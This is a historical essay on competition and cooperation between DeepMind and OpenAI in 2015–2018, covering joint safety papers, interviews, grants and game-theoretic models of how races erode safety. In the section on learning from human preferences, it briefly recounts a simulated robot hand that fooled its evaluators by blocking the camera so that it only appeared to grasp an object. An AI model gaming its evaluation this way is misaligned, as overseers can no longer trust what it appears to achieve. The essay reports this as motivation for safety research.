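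OpenAI Five, the successor to the one-against-one program, was a team of five neural networks that played a restricted version of the full Dota game. It practised the equivalent of 180 years of play a day on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, which OpenAI rented from Google. It beat a team of strong players in August 2018, then lost both its games against professionals at The International later that month. Sutskever had told Musk what the full game would require in June 2017, six months before AlphaZero appeared.

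A project that takes a year cannot be a reply to something released two days earlier, but a laboratory could still move its announcement by a few days to take headlines from a rival. To show that this happened, historians would need evidence of a planned date that changed after news of the rival. Brockman's messages about The International include a planned date but no such change.

### Teaching a program from human judgements

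On 12 June 2017, researchers from the two laboratories published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The lead author, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. His co-authors included Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who then worked on safety at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a formula for the reward, and a program may earn a high score without doing what the person wanted. OpenAI gave the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People often know good behaviour when they see it but can't write a formula for it, so the researchers had the program learn the reward from people's choices:

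1. The program tries things out, and a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts itself so that its predicted rewards fit the person's choices.
4. The program learns by trial and error to earn more of the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

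The predictor gives each moment of a clip a number and adds up the numbers. If the totals for two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the method assumes a person will prefer the first with probability e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. To save effort, the researchers trained several predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictions differed most.

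The program needed little human feedback. People judged less than 1% of what it did, spending between about half an hour and five hours on a task. On eight simulated robot tasks, after 700 comparisons, the program performed nearly as well as one that received the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Results on Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the racing game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, probably because people gave the program credit for nearly overtaking another car. In *Q\*bert*, the program failed to get past the first level, perhaps because people found the short clips confusing.

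The paper is strong evidence that the laboratories could still work together despite their rivalry. Legg co-wrote it with researchers at OpenAI, whose founders were privately discussing the danger of a dictatorship under his co-founder Hassabis. The collaboration continued after Musk had left OpenAI and it had published its Charter. In November 2018 Leike, Legg, Amodei and others from both laboratories published a second paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which combined human comparisons with examples of people playing.

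The cooperation is weaker evidence against a race, because laboratories can share safety methods while competing over everything else. It may also have mattered little to OpenAI's leaders. On the day the first paper came out, Sutskever sent Musk a long update about compute, Dota and robots that did not mention it. He probably didn't count the paper among OpenAI's main results. He is unlikely to have been hiding a partnership with DeepMind from Musk, since five weeks later he cheerfully reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms.

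OpenAI later used human comparisons to train language models to follow instructions, a method DeepMind's researchers had helped develop. The method became an essential part of ChatGPT, the product that made Hassabis talk of war.

### The borrowed algorithm

DeepMind used OpenAI's algorithm in research it presented in July 2017, often called its parkour research. Simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged creature, learned to run, jump and climb over obstacles, mainly from a reward for moving forward. The researchers varied the terrain instead of designing a separate reward for each movement.

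The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman and his colleagues had developed at OpenAI. A program that learns by trial and error can ruin what it has learned by changing too much after one batch of experience. The version DeepMind used discourages this by subtracting a penalty from the program's objective. The penalty grows as the program's new behaviour departs from the old. DeepMind adapted the method to run on many machines at once.

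DeepMind had learned about the algorithm from a talk that Schulman helped to give at NIPS in December 2016, and its paper appeared about two weeks before OpenAI's. Scientists usually work this way, and OpenAI benefited too, because a famous laboratory had just shown that the method was useful. Sutskever stressed in his update to Musk that DeepMind had stated explicitly in its papers where the algorithm came from. He seems to have wanted credit for the idea more than exclusive use of it.

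### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is harder to classify because it looked cooperative, but OpenAI's leaders saw rivalry in it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016. Its stated purpose was to develop good practices for AI, improve public understanding and provide a forum for discussing the technology's effects. DeepMind took part alongside Google, and Suleyman was one of the partnership's two interim chairs.

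Brockman claimed that Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder" in a January 2018 email to Musk about expanding OpenAI. In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and contrasted real safety work with the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. OpenAI could not match Google's salaries or computers, so it depended heavily on seeming more public-spirited. A respectable body that made Google and Facebook look responsible could weaken that advantage, whatever its founders intended.

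The timing fits Brockman's suspicion, since the partnership appeared nine months after OpenAI, but he offered no evidence about Hassabis's motive. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had little reason to join a scheme against a small non-profit, and DeepMind's founders had wanted outside oversight since 2014. If they meant to isolate OpenAI, it is strange that Amodei joined the partnership's board in January 2017, while he was working at OpenAI, and that OpenAI became a member later that year.

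Brockman wasn't hostile to the partnership either. He recommended that the woman who ran it join OpenAI's board, because she would "bring a lot of outside credibility", and he mentioned the partnership's origin when he did so.

### Who was watching whom

OpenAI watched DeepMind constantly. In the January 2018 email, Brockman defended OpenAI's record by saying that only two major demonstrations of working systems had appeared in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program. He also wrote that Dota and AlphaGo had both validated OpenAI's plan to reach AGI through self-play. OpenAI therefore saw DeepMind as a threat, but also measured itself against DeepMind and treated its results as evidence that OpenAI's own methods would work.

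DeepMind's researchers, in turn, read OpenAI's work, used one of its algorithms and wrote papers with its staff, and Hassabis complained to Musk about interviews that OpenAI's founders had given. But none of this shows that DeepMind was hurrying. Before 2019, the relationship is better described as OpenAI pursuing DeepMind than as a race between them, except perhaps in hiring. Few letters from inside DeepMind are public, so others could still change that judgement.

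DeepMind also had closer and richer rivals than OpenAI. Google Brain, which had the same owner, competed with it for computing power. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the two teams had competed and "don't like each other", which made their 2023 merger risky. Musk usually treated Google and DeepMind as one opponent, though Sutskever's GPU estimates counted the two separately.

In 2016, Facebook's laboratory competed with DeepMind more directly than OpenAI did. Hours before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's own Go program was getting close to beating people. Facebook also published software for StarCraft research in the same week of November 2016 that DeepMind announced its StarCraft project, and a large collection of StarCraft games in the week of August 2017 that DeepMind released its StarCraft tools. Close dates don't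 prove a race, but these are better evidence of a race with Facebook than with OpenAI.

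## What researchers and journalists said about the rivalry at the time

The emails between OpenAI's founders stayed private until 2024, so between 2015 and 2018 outsiders had to rely on interviews, conference talks and newspapers to learn about the two laboratories. People often talked about AI races in those years, but they usually meant races between companies in general, or between countries, or a race that might begin later. When researchers mentioned DeepMind and OpenAI together, they often described them as collaborators.

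### The Asilomar conference

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and guest list. DeepMind's three founders attended, as did Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Amodei and Christiano from OpenAI. Musk also helped sponsor the event. Amodei and Legg sat on a panel about what technical research could improve the chances of a good outcome, and Amodei and Leike sat on another about what could go wrong with AGI. The joint paper on learning from human preferences, which all three men co-wrote, appeared five months later.

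On the afternoon of 7 January, Musk and Hassabis joined a nine-person panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?". The physicist Max Tegmark moderated it, according to *Superintelligence* (2017), a page on the website of the panellist Sam Harris. Asked what core challenge people should tackle now, Hassabis named coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners. He thought safety would suffer because it doesn't make an AI more capable and may even make it slightly less so. He expected this to be a big global issue, and a hard one once national governments were involved.

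The wording comes from the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, which used the panel to argue for international regulation. Its rough transcript gives the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's name as "Eric Rinolson" and doesn't identify the speaker of one remark. The conference programme confirms that Hassabis was on the panel but doesn't record what he said, so his exact words are a little uncertain.

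Hassabis also suggested that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures, or perhaps on spending three years verifying their systems. They would have to do this together, because a laboratory that stopped alone for that long would probably fall behind. He didn't name these developers or explain how anyone would check that they had stopped. DeepMind also had more to gain than most from such a pact, because many people thought it was ahead. But he was describing a race that might come near the end of AGI's development, and he did not say that DeepMind was already in one.

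Nick Bostrom, on the same panel, thought the overall pace of AI would be hard to change because such big forces were pushing it. He preferred to make sure that whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. He would have liked the whole transition to go slowly, but the first mover's advantages were so large that he could see this happening only if a single developer was in a position to stop and think.

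This was awkward for OpenAI, because a laboratory that stays close behind the leader to balance it also takes away the leader's spare months. Neither Bostrom nor Musk mentions this in the transcript. Musk said that people were heading for either superintelligence or the destruction of civilisation, so they should ask what a good future with superintelligence would look like. He thought smartphones had already made people into cyborgs, limited by how slowly they could get information out.

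Musk had talked about democratising the outcome, and Brynjolfsson then asked whether AI tended towards "winner take all", with whoever is ahead pulling further ahead. The question was central to the argument for a second laboratory, because if AI does tend that way, a counterweight is both more valuable and harder to maintain. The transcript contains no direct answer. In the remark with no named speaker, somebody calls AI a public risk that needs regulators, even if they are "a bit of a buzz kill". The speaker was probably Musk, since he mentions dealing with the regulators of industries such as cars and aircraft all the time. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked at Google, warned that even a perfectly safe AI would not help much if the political system became totalitarian.

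The conference also produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One of them, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." This is a narrow request, because it covers safety standards but not the pressure to move fast. A laboratory could follow it and still hire, spend and publish results as fast as it could. The principle also doesn't specify who should set the standards or what happens to a team that ignores them.

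### Reasons to expect corner-cutting

That August, Conn (2017) collected researchers' views on the principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute's website. Conn wrote that the first team to make a breakthrough gets the money, prestige and market power, so teams have a reason to skip the slow work of examining their programs. Conn added that a company that refuses to compete may not survive, and quoted Musk's recent remark that companies "kind of have to race" to build AI. If your competitor is racing and you aren't, Musk said, "they will crush you".

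Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected teams racing for a product to find it hard to cooperate. She thought cooperation would be difficult to police, except through developers accepting the principle, and that much would depend on who the other developers were. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and corporations that stood to gain from secrecy. She thought the race could threaten humanity's existence if it ended in superintelligent AI.

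Patrick Lin, another philosopher, was more hopeful. He thought competition was good, but that researchers could avoid an arms race only if they first developed the right culture. He had argued that AI researchers lacked a common culture because they came from so many different fields. This was less true of DeepMind and OpenAI, whose staff went to the same conferences and sometimes wrote papers together.

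Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, called corner-cutting selfish. A developer who neglects safety raises the risk of harm to everybody to improve its own chance of a private gain. Greene thought this made sense only for someone who expected to get a disproportionate share of the benefits of racing. If he is right, developers who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners, as Bostrom had also argued.

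But Greene left out another motive. Someone who sincerely believes that a rival will misuse AGI might accept extra danger to beat that rival for the public's sake, and wouldn't feel selfish for doing so.

John Havens, an executive director at the engineering association IEEE, gave companies a commercial reason to be careful. He wanted them to include personal data and the treatment of users in their idea of safety. He said companies that took the time to do this would build more trust, while those that cut corners would also be "cutting innovation". This incentive should work for faults that customers notice, but less well for a fault that appears only when an AI becomes very powerful, because customers would have no reason to complain before then.

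None of the article's contributors gave an example of a laboratory that had cut corners. They reasoned from how companies generally behave, and their reasoning applied as much to self-driving cars or photo software as to AGI. At the end, Conn mentioned the Partnership on AI as a hopeful sign, but noted that most of its members were Western while companies in China were trying to catch up.

### What the laboratories' staff said

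In *#3*, a podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei of OpenAI how AI developers could avoid an arms race. Amodei answered that the recent joint paper with DeepMind was partly an attempt to get the organisations working together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while. When people at the major laboratories are friends, he said, they have less fear and uncertainty about each other and can work out their disagreements. He hoped this could still work when many more organisations joined in, but he didn't think it would be easy.

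According to the podcast's written summary, the two laboratories were cooperating to ensure that "there's no race to deploy technologies before they're shown to be safe", but in the conversation Amodei claimed only that friendship makes conflict less likely.

His experience came from a small part of OpenAI. Of about 55 staff, only he and Christiano were on the safety team, with a third person about to start. Safety researchers at rival labs can be on excellent terms while their employers compete for people and computers.

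Amodei thought OpenAI and DeepMind were very similar. Both focused on reinforcement learning, both had safety teams, and they probably spent more time thinking about AGI than anyone else, though OpenAI was smaller and choosier about hiring. Their similarity made it easy to write a paper together, but it also made them each other's nearest competitors.

He also said that OpenAI, as an institution, believed that it had to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety, and that a laboratory at the forefront would be better able to build safety into the final system. This belief could keep OpenAI hurrying without any hostility towards DeepMind, because anyone who holds it will see falling behind as a loss for safety. It also makes speed pressure hard to separate from concern about safety, because both are reasons to buy the same processors.

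When Wiblin asked whether it would be good or bad for AI to arrive sooner, Amodei found it hard to say. He thought more time was always better for safety alone. But some of the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case delay would only postpone the rush to solve them. Wiblin compared this to a student who always writes the essay the night before, for whom the date of the deadline hardly matters.

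Amodei thought the answer depended partly on politics. A couple of years earlier he had often argued that AGI should come during a relatively peaceful period, which favoured building it soon. By 2017 he was less sure that the period was peaceful. He thought waiting would do no harm if the recent instability was temporary, but waiting too long might be bad if things were getting steadily worse. He saw the speed of AI development as a product of the whole field, and preferred to work on things he could influence, such as safety research and cooperation between laboratories.

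Leike, who by then worked at DeepMind, was if anything warmer about OpenAI. He said in *#23* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the two laboratories had only just started to collaborate on technical safety, that follow-up work was under way, and that he would like to see them "working more closely together". The episode came out in March 2018, but Leike described DeepMind's StarCraft tools as recently released, so he was probably speaking in the second half of 2017. DeepMind's safety team was small, and he badly wanted more people to join it.

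Leike did not seem worried that ordinary AI research might bring danger closer. Some people who wanted to work on safety hesitated to do research that made AI more capable, and he thought they shouldn't worry too much about it and should build up their skills first. This was career advice rather than a considered view on how fast AI should be developed, but he is unlikely to have given it if he had thought that every advance fed a dangerous race between DeepMind and OpenAI.

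Christiano took competition more seriously than either of them. In an interview that 80,000 Hours (2018) first released that October, he said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason AI safety was a problem. He thought the phrase "arms race" was too narrow, because the pressure would exist even without conflict. Whoever develops technology faster ends up with a larger share of the world's resources, so anyone who goes slowly while others don't loses out. But he added that even without competitors, people would want to use AI as soon as it was practical, because most of them care a lot about having nicer things next year. He guessed that the problem might then be about a third as large.

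If Christiano's rough guess was right, competition of all kinds accounted for most of the danger, but removing one competitor would remove only a small part of it. He also thought that people who cared about safety should start new AI development projects only if they had a very significant reason, since agreements become harder to reach as the number of developers grows. He was making a general point and added that it was "not a huge deal", but the laboratory he worked for had itself been such a new project three years before.

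### Why a grantmaker concerned about risk backed OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. The annual $10 million equalled about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it wanted a close relationship with a laboratory that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought DeepMind and OpenAI fitted that description best.

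Open Philanthropy considered its relationship with OpenAI more important than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on safety and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years or perhaps less, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks.

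Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI at the start. It thought that distributing AI widely might reduce the danger, but might also increase it if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. It listed Alexander's essay on openness among its sources. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI's more recent statements allowed for secrecy.

In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy didn't discuss how a stronger OpenAI would affect DeepMind, or whether it would make either laboratory hurry. It said it could not easily communicate its full thinking, so it may have considered this privately. The question was directly relevant because OpenAI could spend the grant on anything and, by Open Philanthropy's own account, most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had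 responded by proposing general support.

Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI, planned to ask later whether OpenAI still seemed to be among the few leading AI groups. That was sensible for a funder that wanted influence at the front of the field, but it also gave OpenAI another reason to stay there. The incentive was probably mild, because Open Philanthropy also planned to ask about safety and shared values.

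Amodei and Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before it appeared. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. These ties don't prove that the reasoning was wrong, but they make the page a poor place to look for criticism of OpenAI or its place in the competition.

### A feud, a hunt for staff and a contest between states

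Newspapers focused more on the people than on the laboratories. The headline of the New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) presented the dispute as a quarrel between two rich men, with Zuckerberg rather than Hassabis as Musk's opponent. In its account of the Asilomar conference, the newspaper introduced Hassabis as the head of an influential laboratory and a fellow guest. It described OpenAI's explicit goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. This emphasized the founders' concern about safety, but Musk and Altman had put at least as much weight on keeping AI out of one company's hands.

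Leike thought the argument between Musk and Zuckerberg had done harm. He told Wiblin that it was polarising people into those focused on immediate issues, such as self-driving cars and unemployment, and those alarmed about the far future. He would have preferred a calmer discussion in which the public understood more about developments in AI.

When OpenAI's first tax filing became available, other reporters at the New York Times and MIT Technology Review covered the salaries as part of a hunt for scarce staff. Their stories matched OpenAI's situation but contained little about DeepMind in particular. *Wired* instead emphasized cooperation in its article on the laboratories' joint paper. Wiblin listed the article in his podcast notes under the headline "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse".

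By 2018 much of the discussion of AI races was about countries. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the mainstream media portrayed the AI arms race as one between the United States and China. It expected many races instead, because AI is software with countless uses, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a battleship. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) asked whether "arms race" was the right term for what the United States, China and Russia were doing, but accepted that they were plainly competing over military uses. The investor Ian Hogarth argued in *AI Nationalism* that accelerating progress in machine learning could create instability between and within nations.

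DeepMind was in London and belonged to an American company, and OpenAI was in San Francisco, so to someone worried about China the two were more or less on the same side. Such a person might want both to go faster, and might see their rivalry as a strength and think that a pact to slow down would help China.

### Talk of a race as a danger in itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), researchers at the University of Cambridge, examined the increasingly common description of AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They wrote their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in November 2017. It shared the best paper award, sponsored by the Partnership on AI, at a conference on AI and ethics the following February.

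The paper treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Talk alone could do this. Suppose a laboratory's director keeps hearing that other companies are racing and will crush anyone who doesn't. He hires faster, tells outsiders less and postpones some checks. His competitors, who had not planned to race, notice and conclude that the warnings were true, which gives them a reason to start.

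Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk of a race reflected real changes, including competition between companies' research groups for a limited pool of talented researchers and China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership in AI. The only evidence they cited about laboratories concerned hiring.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about race talk is difficult to apply consistently, because people who want to prevent a race have to mention it. Hassabis and Musk both talked publicly about races in 2017. Hassabis did so to ask for agreements on safety, while Musk, in his remark about being crushed, told companies that they had little choice. Musk's kind of talk seems more likely to start a race, though even a plea for cooperation may persuade somebody that rivals are close behind. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage researchers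 to work together, and asked what the research community could do.

### Whether it was too early to worry

According to Amodei, most of his colleagues at OpenAI considered safety worth thinking about, but many did not know whether anyone could usefully work on it so far ahead of AGI. He believed they could, and had written papers to show how. But he too thought it was "relatively early in the game", and that there was a substantial chance the gloomier analyses were based on a misunderstanding of the problem. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that researchers would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to it.

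He didn't accept that this made the worry overblown, and said it is right to install a fire alarm even though a barbecue sometimes sets it off. Christiano answered a similar objection in 2018. He thought there was a reasonable chance that AI would replace people in most economically useful work within 20 years, though he saw no compelling evidence for it. In his view, the strongest doubt about working on safety was that the problem might be easy enough for researchers to solve in the normal course of their jobs. He replied that nobody knew yet, and that if the problem turned out to be very hard, people would want to find out early enough to reach agreements.

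If AGI was many decades away, neither laboratory had a good reason to take risks for a few months' lead. But a team that wrongly thinks AGI is near will hurry just as much as one that is right.

### Who said that DeepMind and OpenAI were racing

Several of these people had every opportunity to describe a race between the two laboratories and did not:

| How they described the situation | Who |
|---|---|
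| DeepMind and OpenAI as collaborators | Amodei, Leike |
| DeepMind and OpenAI as the two leading laboratories of their kind | Open Philanthropy |
| Companies or developers racing, now or later | Hassabis, Bostrom, Musk, Craw, Schneider |
| Competitive pressure on everybody | Christiano |
| Companies competing for researchers, and states for leadership | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| States competing with each other | CNAS, Defense One |
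| A feud between Musk and Zuckerberg | The New York Times |

Amodei and Leike were both recruiting for small safety teams that depended on each other's goodwill, and neither had much to gain by calling the other's employer an opponent. Their silence about a race is therefore weaker evidence against a rivalry than their joint papers, which took effort to produce.

The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* came closer than other public writing of the period to naming the two as competitors, but it attributed the danger mainly to new laboratories that OpenAI's publications might help create. OpenAI's founders had been blunter. Altman told Levy in 2015 that he did not want AI to be usable only by Google, and Musk said in 2016 that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI. Since Google owned DeepMind, readers could have inferred from these remarks that OpenAI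 was meant to counterbalance DeepMind, but not how much OpenAI's founders were hurrying.

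## A model of why competing teams might cut safety

Hassabis, Craw and Greene all expected competing developers to cut corners, but none of them worked out how much a race would reduce safety or what would make the reduction larger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had tried to answer both questions with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI existed. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

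In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

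### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses safety level *s*, and the trailing team decides whether to choose a lower one.

1. If the trailing team loses, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*. Losing is therefore worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it.
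2. If the trailing team wins with safety level *t*, winning is worth *t*. It will not go below *t* = (1 − *e*)*s*, because it would then do better by losing.
3. Since it starts *d* behind, it can win only if *t* is less than *s* − *d*.
4. The leader therefore keeps its place if *s* − *d* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives both this formula and the trailing team's level, (1 − *e*)*d*/*e*, as a special case of a more general model.

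If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

Both teams would prefer a safer race. When enmity is 0.4, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 to the trailing team. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.6 to its rival. But the trailing team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.6 to almost 0.8. The leader would have to cut its own safety slightly to stay ahead, the trailing team would cut again, and so on until the leader's safety fell to 0.5.

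### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains *µ* as how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions, so the risk is lower.

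Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or just ruin a win it would have had anyway.

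If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, two very strong teams will take big risks when they are closely matched. Public knowledge is therefore usually less safe when capability matters a lot. When capability matters less and enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the third row.

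Adding teams never reduces the risk when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, or when no team knows any, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In the table, the risk falls from 3% to 1%.

### DeepMind and OpenAI in the model

DeepMind's large lead makes a safer outcome more likely. But the model measures a lead in units of safety, so a lead of 1 means DeepMind could take every precaution and still beat a rival that took none. Nobody knows how to convert DeepMind's advantage in money and GPUs into a value of *d*.

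If all teams feel the same enmity and know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. If Facebook was closer to DeepMind than OpenAI was in 2016, OpenAI's founding would not have changed how careful DeepMind could be. That might not hold if OpenAI was more hostile than Facebook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook is 0.2 behind and has enmity of 0.25, which lets DeepMind choose a safety level of 0.8. If OpenAI is 0.4 behind but has enmity of 1, DeepMind can choose a safety level of only 0.4.

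In the model, Musk's enmity increases the danger, and it matters more than anything Hassabis felt in return. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation for two teams uses only the trailing team's. Even a leader with no ill will has to cut safety if a hostile rival is close enough to overtake it. This would have affected DeepMind only if its leaders saw OpenAI as a threat, and Mallaby's account suggests that they didn't in 2016.

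Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because two sides are already rivals or because losing would do great harm. Both reasons applied to Musk, who distrusted Hassabis personally and feared a world in which one man controlled AI. But no one can measure his enmity, and he did not run OpenAI alone. Brockman's remark that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" suggests he thought a disaster would be worse than losing, which would put Brockman's enmity below 1.

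Staff from the two labs who worked together probably encouraged safety by reducing enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". The joint papers' effect on enmity is hard to measure. Amodei's friendships with people at DeepMind would have helped only if they influenced whoever decided how much safety to give up.

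It is unclear whether publishing results raises or lowers the risk. Published results show rivals how capable a laboratory is, which can do either, depending on *µ* and enmity. They also spread ideas, which Bostrom expected to shrink the leader's advantage and Karpathy expected to increase that advantage.

A lab that publishes its research freely also loses the ability to bargain with it. *The IAEA Solution* models a technology competition in which the leader shares some discoveries with a trailing rival in return for the rival's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. DeepMind could not have made OpenAI such an offer with research it had already published.

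### If luck matters

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. A team whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)). Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the level of enmity. A team ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20.

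When luck matters a lot, cutting safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so teams have less reason to do it. Luck also weakens the surprising result that public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity of 0.9, that result holds only when *m* is above about 6.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was willing to spend far more and, they believe, to accept more danger.

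Sutskever's view of AI changed in a similar direction. In early 2016 he thought the field still lacked key ideas, which suggests that luck might decide the race. By mid-2017 he thought bigger experiments reliably brought progress. If he was right, luck now mattered less in the race, and cutting corners had become more tempting.

### If teams can slow down and watch each other

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) criticises this for leaving out whether teams can observe each other and coordinate over time. In its own model, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did, but when they can't monitor each other well, each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

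In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen that ends both firms' profits. The model drops the assumption that nothing can go wrong before the race ends. The danger continues even if the leader pauses, because its existing AI is still too advanced for the available safety methods.

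They find that both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high enough, only pacing is an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's result on information. Knowing a rival's strength can tempt a team to cut safety if it chooses only once, but firms that choose repeatedly can use that knowledge to check that a rival has slowed down.

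In the model's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader eventually pauses. OpenAI's haste in 2017 therefore doesn't show whether the two labs were in this equilibrium. DeepMind's response once its AI became dangerous would be more telling, but that situation never arose in these years.

### If somebody enforces rules

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models development as many rounds, with a small reward for each round and a big prize at the end. Unsafe teams move faster by a factor *v* (*s* in the paper), but they may be caught and lose a round's reward. They also have a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything.

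If the prize is close and much bigger than the other rewards, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones only when *v*(1 − *p*) is more than 1. With *v* = 1.5, this means a setback risk below 33%. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so teams have an incentive to be unsafe at much higher risks. In the model, safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78% for the same *v*.

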